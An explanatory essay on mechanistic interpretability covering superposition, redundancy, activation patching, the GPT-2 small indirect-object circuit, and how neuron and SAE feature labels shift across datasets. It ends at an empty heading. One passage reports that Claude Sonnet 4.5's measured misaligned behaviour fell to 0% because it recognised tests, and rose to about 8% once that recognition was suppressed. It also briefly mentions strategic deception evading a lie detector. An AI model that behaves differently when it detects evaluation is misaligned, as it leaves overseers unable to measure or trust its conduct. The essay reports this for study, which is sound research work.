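# How superposition, redundancy and single-distribution testing mislead interpretability claims

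## Superposition, redundancy and the tests that interpretability relies on

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Most of its results are claims about a part, such as that a certain neuron responds to legal text or that a certain group of attention heads carries out a grammatical task. Researchers test these claims in two ways. One is to record a part's activations (the numbers it outputs) over a set of inputs and look for a property shared by the inputs that produce high activations. The other is to remove or replace the part's output while the network runs and measure how much the prediction changes.

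Both tests assume that each part of a neural network has one function, which is often false. A network can represent many properties of its input in the same few numbers, which is called superposition. What a reading seems to mean then depends on which of those properties appear in the test inputs. A network can also be redundant, with several parts that do the same job, so removing any one of them may change very little.

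### The residual stream

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from the current position and earlier ones, and researchers say the head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word is high. The second stage, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a set of neurons that works on each position separately.

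No head or MLP overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer $l$

$$z_l = z_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the sum of the heads' outputs and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every possible next token. A further function turns the logits into probabilities.

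The additive design makes components (heads, MLP layers, neurons, or anything else one can intervene on separately) easier to study, because the final logits are close to a sum of the components' contributions. It also makes the stream crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the dimensions that carry their outputs by about a hundred to one.

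### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they aren't confident in any single definition. They work with a picture in which each feature has a direction, a vector in activation space, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Taking the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. If all the directions are perpendicular, every reading is exact. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $m$ features must let some directions overlap. A reading of one feature then includes a little of the others,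 an effect called interference.

Three features in a plane are enough to see the trouble. Put their directions 120 degrees apart:

- f1 = (1, 0)
- f2 = (−1/2, 0.87)
- f3 = (−1/2, −0.87)

Suppose a researcher examines the direction d = (1/2, 0.87), and each feature has strength 1 when present. The middle column below gives the score along d. The last column gives what a simple decoder recovers by taking the dot product with each feature's own direction and setting negative results to zero (the ReLU function, standard in neural networks).

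| Features present | Score along d | Decoder's values for f1, f2, f3 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| f3 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| f1 and f2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| f1, f2 and f3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

On a corpus without f2, d is positive exactly when f1 is present, so the researcher will label it an f1 detector. On a corpus without f1, the same direction looks like an f2 detector. Each label will hold on any number of fresh samples from the corpus that suggested it, so a larger test set of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. The direction is the exact opposite of f3's, which neither label captures. This also happens in real networks. For example, the apparent meaning of one neuron in the language model BERT changes with the dataset.

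Training can produce this arrangement because it lets the network represent a third feature with only rare errors. As the first three rows of the table show, the decoder is exact when only one feature is present, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this geometry, and Elhage's group had earlier identified the equilateral triangle as the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features. Sparse features are rarely present. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more.

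Suppose two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and each is independently present with probability $p$. The ReLU decoder fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. It then misses both, so the total expected error is $2p^2$. Giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other has an expected error of $p$. At $p$ = 1%, sharing reduces the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty.

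However, this all describes the training inputs. The error from superposition depends on how often the features occur together, and in another set of inputs they may occur together constantly. If f1 were "legal text" and f2 "French", nearly every input in a collection of French contracts would fall in the fourth row of the table, where both features are read at half strength. When all three features are present at full strength, the activation is the zero vector, the same as when none are present. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

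Which features share space depends partly on which ones occur together in the training data. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to interfere with one another, while features that usually occurred together ended up nearly perpendicular when there was room. The overlaps therefore seldom show up on the training data. This may also explain why narrow datasets can give such clean results, because the related features in such a dataset may have almost no superposition among themselves.

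Overlap can also help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear together in passages of Wikipedia text. With tight compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, the networks placed correlated words close together, so that interference between them reinforced the signal. For example, the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". But this benefit depends on the correlations in the training sample. The paper notes that on test samples with different correlations, the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal, and if every month is present at once, the contributions to "Christmas" cancel.

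It is an open question how closely these small models resemble a large language model. Elhage's group called it very unclear what to generalize from theirs. Prieto's group found some resemblance, since its networks reproduce the clusters of related features and the circle of months that other researchers had found in real language models.

Polysemanticity is often confused with superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and superposition is only one possible cause. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and we rotate both directions together by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and the right check is the angle between the feature directions.

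### Weights that exist only because of overlap

Superposition also affects the connections between layers. If two successive layers both hold overlapping features, many of the effective weights between their features serve no purpose and arise only from the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, call these interference weights and distinguish them from real weights. They consider defining interference either as the gap between the observed weight and an ideal one, or as the change in the network's loss from deleting the weight. When they trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs and the interference weights were unrelated between runs.

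Interference weights do affect the output, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). They can't be identified by their small size, because in realistic cases they overlap in magnitude with other weights. The paper presents all of this with low confidence, including its suggestion that alignment work could perhaps ignore interference weights. For someone testing a claim about a mechanism, a non-zero connection between two features is not yet evidence that the network uses it.

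### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use two tools to find feature directions in a real network, where they don't know the directions in advance. One is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one named property from the activations. In the triangle example, training a probe means choosing d, and if f2 is absent from the corpus, training doesn't push d away from f2.

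Probes can also understate how much information about a feature is present. When two features share one dimension, the best linear readout of either feature explains half of its variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains about 99% of it at $p$ = 1%. So when a linear probe scores low, the feature may still be present, and a nonlinear layer may be able to read it well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. SAEs are designed to undo superposition, on the premise that it is present. Researchers then name the dictionary entries by looking at which inputs in a dataset activate them, so the names still depend on that dataset.

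### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Claims about mechanisms need a different kind of example, and the field has a standard one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes unfinished sentences of this form:

> "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

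The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to name the person who is not the subject of the last clause. The sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference doesn't account for other words, though. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations like "the".

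The authors claim that 26 heads do most of the work. Such a claim names a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. The algorithm they attribute to it is simple. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads, at the end of the sentence, use that signal to steer attention away from "John". What remains is to copy the name that is left, and the heads at this last step are the ones that matter most in what follows:

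- **Name movers** (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, written as layer and head, both counted from zero) attend to "Mary" from the final position and raise its logit. The authors checked that these heads copy names in general by feeding name tokens through the heads' weights. The input name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
- **Negative name movers** (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang's group speculates that they hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.
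- **Backup name movers**, eight heads in all, contribute little in normal operation and take over the copying when the name movers are out of action.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later classified heads from their weights alone, so its results don't depend on IOI sentences. It labelled all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them, which is good support for those roles. It also found that each of these five heads implements many other relations, so "name mover" fairly describes what head 9.9 does on IOI sentences but not everything it does.

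### Removing and replacing components

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative: zero (zero ablation), its average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation). If the logit difference falls, the component was increasing it. Replacing the direct output of 10.7 or 11.10 raises the logit difference, which means these components were reducing it. A search that looks only for drops will miss such components.

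Activation patching is the more general technique. One runs the model on a first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones. With a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, there are two ways round:

- **Noising** puts corrupted activations into the clean run. It tests whether the component is necessary, given that everything else is intact.
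- **Denoising** puts clean activations into the corrupted run. It tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

For IOI, the corrupted prompt might replace Mary, John and John in the sentence above with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes only the information about who is the indirect object. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. They also point out that the results in either direction concern the difference between the two prompts. A component that handles something both prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, will show no effect however important it is.

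Removing or otherwise altering a component can change the output directly and through other components that respond to the change. The total effect is the change in the output when the rest of the network responds normally. The direct effect is the change when every other component stays fixed at its original value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines both effects formally and shows that, in a transformer, one can calculate the direct effect by passing the change in the component's output through the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling held constant.

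The two can differ enormously. The heads that detect the repeated "John" work at the position of the second "John", while the prediction comes from the end of the sentence. Nothing passes between positions except through attention heads, so the direct effect of these heads on the answer is exactly zero, although the circuit depends on them. (Usage varies a little. When Wang's group measured direct effects, it let the change pass through later MLPs as well and blocked only other attention heads, so numbers from the two papers are not strictly comparable.)

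### How redundancy differs from superposition

The total effect of removing a head is often smaller than the direct effect, even though removal takes away the head's own contribution and may also break whatever depended on it. Suppose that a name mover contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and that when it is removed, a later head raises its own contribution by 1.5. The direct effect is a loss of 2.0, but the total effect is a loss of only 0.5. Someone who measured only the total effect would conclude that the head was minor.

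Heimersheim and Nanda compare this situation to an OR gate. If either component A or component B is enough for the behaviour, noising only one does nothing, because the other is still clean, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. When a mechanism needs both A and B, as in an AND gate, noising either one disrupts the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it. Real backup is usually partial, so removing one component has a reduced effect, rather than no effect as in an ideal OR gate.

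Superposition and redundancy distort ablation results in opposite ways. When a component carries several features in superposition, ablating it removes all of them, so the damage on a given test set may come from a feature other than the one under study. Redundancy can make an ablation show too little effect, because other components can perform the same function. Both problems can affect the same head. The name movers, for example, have backups on the IOI task and perform many other functions elsewhere. Superposition may also contribute to redundancy. McGrath and colleagues mention it as one suggested explanation of why later layers compensate for a removal, but they do not test it.

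Redundancy depends on the inputs, as does the meaning of the direction d. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and that parts more likely look redundant when one examines only a slice of the training data. Their eight backup heads fit that description. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it, and the last seems to track the subjects of clauses. When the name movers are removed, all eight directly affect the answer on IOI sentences, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on other text.

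## Stating the claim and choosing the inputs to test it on

The claim "head 9.9 moves names" could mean that the head attends to names, that it raises the logit of the name it attends to, or that GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task without it. Each reading calls for a different experiment, and until the researcher picks one, almost any result can count as support.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) improve a claim of this kind over four drafts. The first draft is that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is undefined. The second predicts that such neurons exist. That is testable, but some would exist by chance, so finding them means little. The third predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy on test data. The fourth also predicts which inputs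 will be affected and by how much. Ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the more selective the neuron, the larger the drop should be. The fourth draft also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The last draft still has a gap, because backup neurons could hide the effect of the ablation. A claim therefore has to include the method for measuring the effect as well as its expected size.

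### The parts of a testable claim

For head 9.9, a testable version might look like this:

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Component | Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, at the final position |
| Quantity measured | The head's direct effect on the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and hold all other components fixed |
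| Population of inputs | IOI sentences from new templates, written by someone who has not seen the original 15 |
| Refuting result | The logit difference falls by less than 0.5 on average, or falls on fewer than 90% of the sentences |

The numbers in the last row are illustrative. A drop of 0.5 is about a seventh of the average logit difference that Wang's group measured, and one could defend a higher or lower threshold. Comparing head 9.9 with the other heads in its layer might be better, since it is hard to know in advance what counts as a large drop.

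The table specifies the direct effect because the backup name movers can hide much of the total effect. A claim that head 9.9 is necessary to the model would have to use the total effect, and it may well be false even if the claim in the table is true.

The claim includes the requirement about 90% of sentences because averages can mislead. An average drop of 0.5 could mean a drop of 0.5 on every sentence, or a drop of 5 on one sentence in ten and no change on the rest. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) criticizes current work for this inconsistency, where the same intervention often fails to produce the same change on similar inputs. It calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

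Researchers should also set these bars before they run the analysis, because otherwise they can settle for a weaker claim without saying so when the result disappoints. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits this practice with three of its most useful results. One was that the estimates from attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, were negatively correlated with the measured patching effects near the end of training.

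In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) would add a list of assumptions. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. The backup name movers violate it unless one holds the other components fixed. Lin and Liu looked at ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of them, and nothing they counted as a test of falsifiability. But they chose the papers by hand, and only one person coded them. A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers but gave the coders only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly show whether a paper has such a section. I would treat this as evidence that the gap exists, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how common the gap is.

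### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", where claims on each rung need stronger evidence than those on the rung below. Its running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

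The weakest claim is association. The researcher collects prompts, notes whether the model refuses each one, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict refusal. If they do, the researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

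Researchers intervene by overwriting the activations and comparing the refusal rate with the baseline. A change in the rate is evidence that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), or that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways may work equally well.

A counterfactual question is about one particular run, for example what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that jailbroke it. The answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which is an explicit account of which variables affect which.

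Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching doesn't reach this top rung, because a counterfactual also requires working out the unobserved factors behind the original run and holding them fixed. This seems too strict for a transformer that runs without random sampling. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed computes what the model would have done. Concepts are harder to test this way, because a vector substituted to add "refusal" may change other things too, and the rerun doesn't show which change made the difference. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

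The same group checked 186 claims from 50 papers for wording that goes beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of them, the language allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. The share fell to 47% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are uncertain because language models did most of the classifying, and seven models given the same instructions produced rates from 34% to 66%. The study measured only wording, not whether the findings were right.

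One problem is that researchers don't agree on what the usual verbs mean. The instructions for this study put "encodes" on the top rung, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. It is safer to state the measured quantity, such as how much replacing a given output lowers the logit difference on a given set of prompts.

### What the evidence leaves open

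Joshi and colleagues also borrow the term *estimand* from causal inference. It means the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For a probe, the estimand is how well a classifier can read refusal from the activations, while for an ablation it is how much removing a component changes the refusal rate. If a researcher measures how well refusal can be read but concludes that a component controls it, the conclusion is about a different estimand from the one measured.

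An *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish. The paper's analogy is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the earlier triangle example, "d detects f1" and "d detects f1 or f2" belong to the same class on any corpus without f2, but a single input containing only f2 separates them. Evidence *identifies* an answer when all the explanations consistent with that evidence agree on the answer. When they disagree, good results on the available data offer little protection against a wrong answer, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

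*Transportability* is about whether a causal effect measured in one setting holds in another. Suppose that adding a certain vector to a model's activations makes its answers more honest on one set of prompts. Whether the vector has the same effect on another set depends on how the two sets differ and whether those differences change the effect. This is why the "legal text" reading in the earlier example doesn't hold for French contracts.

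### Why a random held-out split is not enough

Machine learning researchers usually test on a randomly held-out part of the dataset. This guards against conclusions that rest on quirks of particular examples. But the held-out part comes from the same population as the rest, so it has the same kinds of wording, topics and combinations of features.

Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 IOI sentences from 15 templates and sets aside 200 at random for testing. The chance that a given template is missing from the other 800 is $(14/15)^{800}$, or about 1 in $10^{24}$. On average, 53 of those 800 sentences share a given test sentence's template and differ only in the words filled in. Setting aside all the sentences from three templates instead would at least test new wording, with no extra work. But no split can distinguish between two explanations that agree on every sentence the templates can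 produce.

### Inputs that can prove the claim wrong

**Paraphrases and new templates** keep the task but change the wording, which can reveal that a finding depends on word order or a stock phrase. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that revert when someone rephrases the prompt. Before testing the component, one should check that the full model still does the task on the new wording. If it doesn't, a smaller effect may only mean that the behaviour is absent.

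Testing the claim on another corpus changes many things at once, including which features occur together, so it is a good way to find a second feature that the first corpus lacked. But if the claim fails, you can't tell which change caused the failure without going back to pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.

**Cases where rival explanations disagree** are often the most informative per example. According to the algorithm that Wang's group proposed, the model detects the repeated name and copies the other one. A rival might say that the model tracks who is giving and who is receiving. On the standard sentences both explanations predict "Mary". Now consider:

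> "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to"

Both names now occur twice, so avoiding the repeated name no longer favors "Mary", but the rival explanation still predicts it. The same approach helps with labels. If the honest statements in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that tracks formality can be mistaken for an honesty feature. Probes have the same problem. Testing on casual honest statements and formal lies would separate the two. This approach requires someone to think of the rival explanation first.

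**A sample of pretraining text**, or of a similar public corpus if the developer hasn't released the original, shows what a component does most of the time. An attention head that seems to do arithmetic when tested on sums may mostly do other things. Random sampling also lets us estimate how often an explanation fails. If it holds on all of 1,000 randomly sampled passages, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of passages in the corpus (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 passages has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample.

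**Inputs found by searching for cases where the explanation fails** address this gap. The search can be manual or automatic, as in adversarial searches for circuit failures. It can show that failures exist and what they have in common, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. If the search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so the researcher has to describe how thoroughly they searched.

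### How general does an explanation need to be?

Researchers disagree about how many of these tests an explanation has to pass. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends partial but useful explanations. It proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards a stated goal. The company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a goal it says still seems far off, partly because of superposition and self-repair.

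The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a vector associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the vector, the rate rose to about 8%. The method was useful even though they had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

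Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. I think the Sonnet example partly supports them. If subtracting the vector also made the model generally more careless, some of the 8% would be a side effect rather than previously hidden behaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out these side effects is a core difficulty. So even this practical use depends on a claim about what the vector does.

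Both sides also cite the failure of probes built on sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team predicted would generalize better to new distributions but mostly didn't. The team takes this as a reason to test ideas on concrete tasks early. Joshi and colleagues see it as a failure of identification, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over. They argue that their framework makes such failures predictable, but they leave testing it on failures nobody has seen yet to future work, so there is little evidence so far that it can predict failures in advance.

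The case for demanding more is clearest in safety, where people may rely on an explanation for inputs that nobody has checked. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. An explanation that is accurate only on a narrow set of inputs can fail without warning, unlike an incomplete one, whose gaps are visible.

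A local explanation can therefore be enough, provided its author reports its intended use, the task that stands in for that use, the inputs tested, and how simpler methods did on the same task. The author should also report at least one test on a different distribution and state the limits of the claim. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues includes an item on these limits, with the example of a claim about English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small that doesn't extend to other languages, larger models or different tasks.

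Someone who claims that an explanation will hold on new inputs needs to state the assumptions this depends on, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion changes if that assumption is false. They also need to report the rival explanations they ruled out and every failure they found in their searches, including those they consider unimportant.

A claim that extends beyond one model needs evidence from other models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that most circuit analysis studies a single model. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or in the same model trained from a different random start. They cite one study, by Tigges and colleagues (2024), that found consistent high-level mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*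 holds work on models as small as GPT-2 small to a higher standard because it is too easy to study quirks that won't generalize.

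## Checking what a neuron or learned feature responds to on several datasets

To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large corpus through the model, find the ten or twenty texts that activate the neuron most strongly, and name what they have in common. The same procedure works for an SAE feature or any other direction in activation space. It takes little effort and nearly always produces a label, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the evidence is only correlational. The top texts may share a property that has nothing to do with why the neuron activated.

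### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the standard warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each number as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

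On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

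To find out how common this was, the group showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which of the three kinds it was. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern counted only if it covered at least three of the ten sentences.

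| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences do resemble each other, since random sets rarely showed a pattern. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. That average doesn't exactly measure how often the meaning changed, because some sets contained more than one pattern. The percentages are rough because there were only five to eight neuron results per corpus, but the gap between 20 of 25 and 4 of 29 is too wide to be due to chance.

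### Why the label changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The Quora questions furthest along a direction are therefore in a different region from the novel sentences furthest along it, and there is no reason to expect them to be about the same thing.

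This doesn't explain why the top ten sentences resemble each other. The group attributes the resemblance to local clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the most extreme sentences in any direction often come from one cluster. If so, the distances among the top ten should look like the distances between each of them and its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances did overlap more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026, where 1 means identical) than when they hadn't (0.010). The difference was statistically significant overall but not in either Wikipedia corpus alone, and both numbers are low, so clustering may be only part of the explanation. Outliers also contribute, since the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the group removed the most unusual 10%.

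Annotator error is the remaining cause. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

The paper separates three kinds of concept that a top-ten list can't tell apart:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies.
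- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

To measure how many directions were global, the group sorted each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, so more than nine in ten of the trends found in one corpus were absent from at least one other. This is still far more than chance would give, since five bands in random order form a steady trend about 1.7% of the time in one corpus and about 1 in 13 million times in four independent corpora. BERT seems to have some global directions, but testing on one corpus can't identify them.

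*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem to the method as well as the data. Looking only at highly activating inputs measures recall, the share of those inputs that fit the label. It doesn't measure how many other inputs fit the label but don't activate the neuron. A label as broad as "English sentence" would therefore score almost perfectly for every neuron in the BERT study.

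### Labels for SAE features

SAE features are often easier to label than single neurons, and a language model now usually writes the labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical pipeline. The model reads documents sampled from across a feature's activation range and writes a label. It then uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This is much better than reading ten top examples, but a label that fits only one corpus will still pass if the other text comes from that corpus.

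Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested what happens on other data. They looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that track answerability, meaning whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. The SAEs had about 131,000 features each. The standard way to search is to take one labelled dataset and keep the features that best separate its two classes. The group used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, which pairs short passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. The best features at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, and their results elsewhere varied widely:

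| Dataset | Why a question is unanswerable | Features chosen on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A variable has no given value | Several did well |
| IDK | A short passage lacks the detail | A few did well |
| Celebrity | The person's name is invented | A few did well |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with the wrong passage | Did badly |

The group also reworded the SQuAD prompt in five ways, which made little difference. A test that used only paraphrases would therefore have passed features that failed on BoolQ.

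The group found better features when it repeated the search on each dataset separately, with at least one exceeding 80% accuracy every time. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those the SQuAD search had picked. The search ranks features only by accuracy on its own dataset, so a feature that tracks how SQuAD's unanswerable questions are written can outrank one that works on more datasets. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature.

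Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training objective of SAEs, together with feature splitting, where an SAE divides a broad concept among several narrow features. There may also be no single feature that tracks answerability on every dataset. The feature that does well on BoolQ may only detect mismatched passages.

Language is another way to change the inputs while keeping the meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script and a fixed rule for converting between them. The features partly carried over. When the same content appeared in different languages, scripts and wordings, the sets of active features had an average overlap of 0.39 (shared features divided by all features active in either version), against 0.13 for a random baseline. The labels carried over less well. Features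 with labels about meaning failed to activate on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Converting the script changes neither the words nor the meaning, so a label that describes only meaning can't fully explain when such a feature is active.

A label can also be wrong on ordinary English text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose public label was about web development instructions. Texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labeled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

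Part of the problem may be how SAEs compute features from activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three overlapping variables. In training, variables 1 and 2 occur together, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 never do. Even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed when 1 and 3 occurred together. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features separately for each input, recovered all three variables. An SAE computes its features in a single step, which training can fit to the combinations in the training data.

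More encouragingly, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that features from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded to both general discussion of them and insecure code. Anthropic calls these observations very preliminary.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a more direct check on one feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The feature is labeled as active when the model is about to state a number or date that it has probably made up. In a second corpus, made up of chat conversations, the examples that activated the feature most strongly fit this label, even in German. GPT-5 then used the label to predict the feature's activation on 24 held-out examples from RAGTruth, a hallucination benchmark, and its predictions correlated with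 the real values at 0.67. With only 24 examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85. The check on the second corpus also covered only the examples with the strongest activation. A stronger test would include numbers that the model gets right, because otherwise the label "about to state a specific number" might explain the results just as well.

### Would another SAE have found the same feature?

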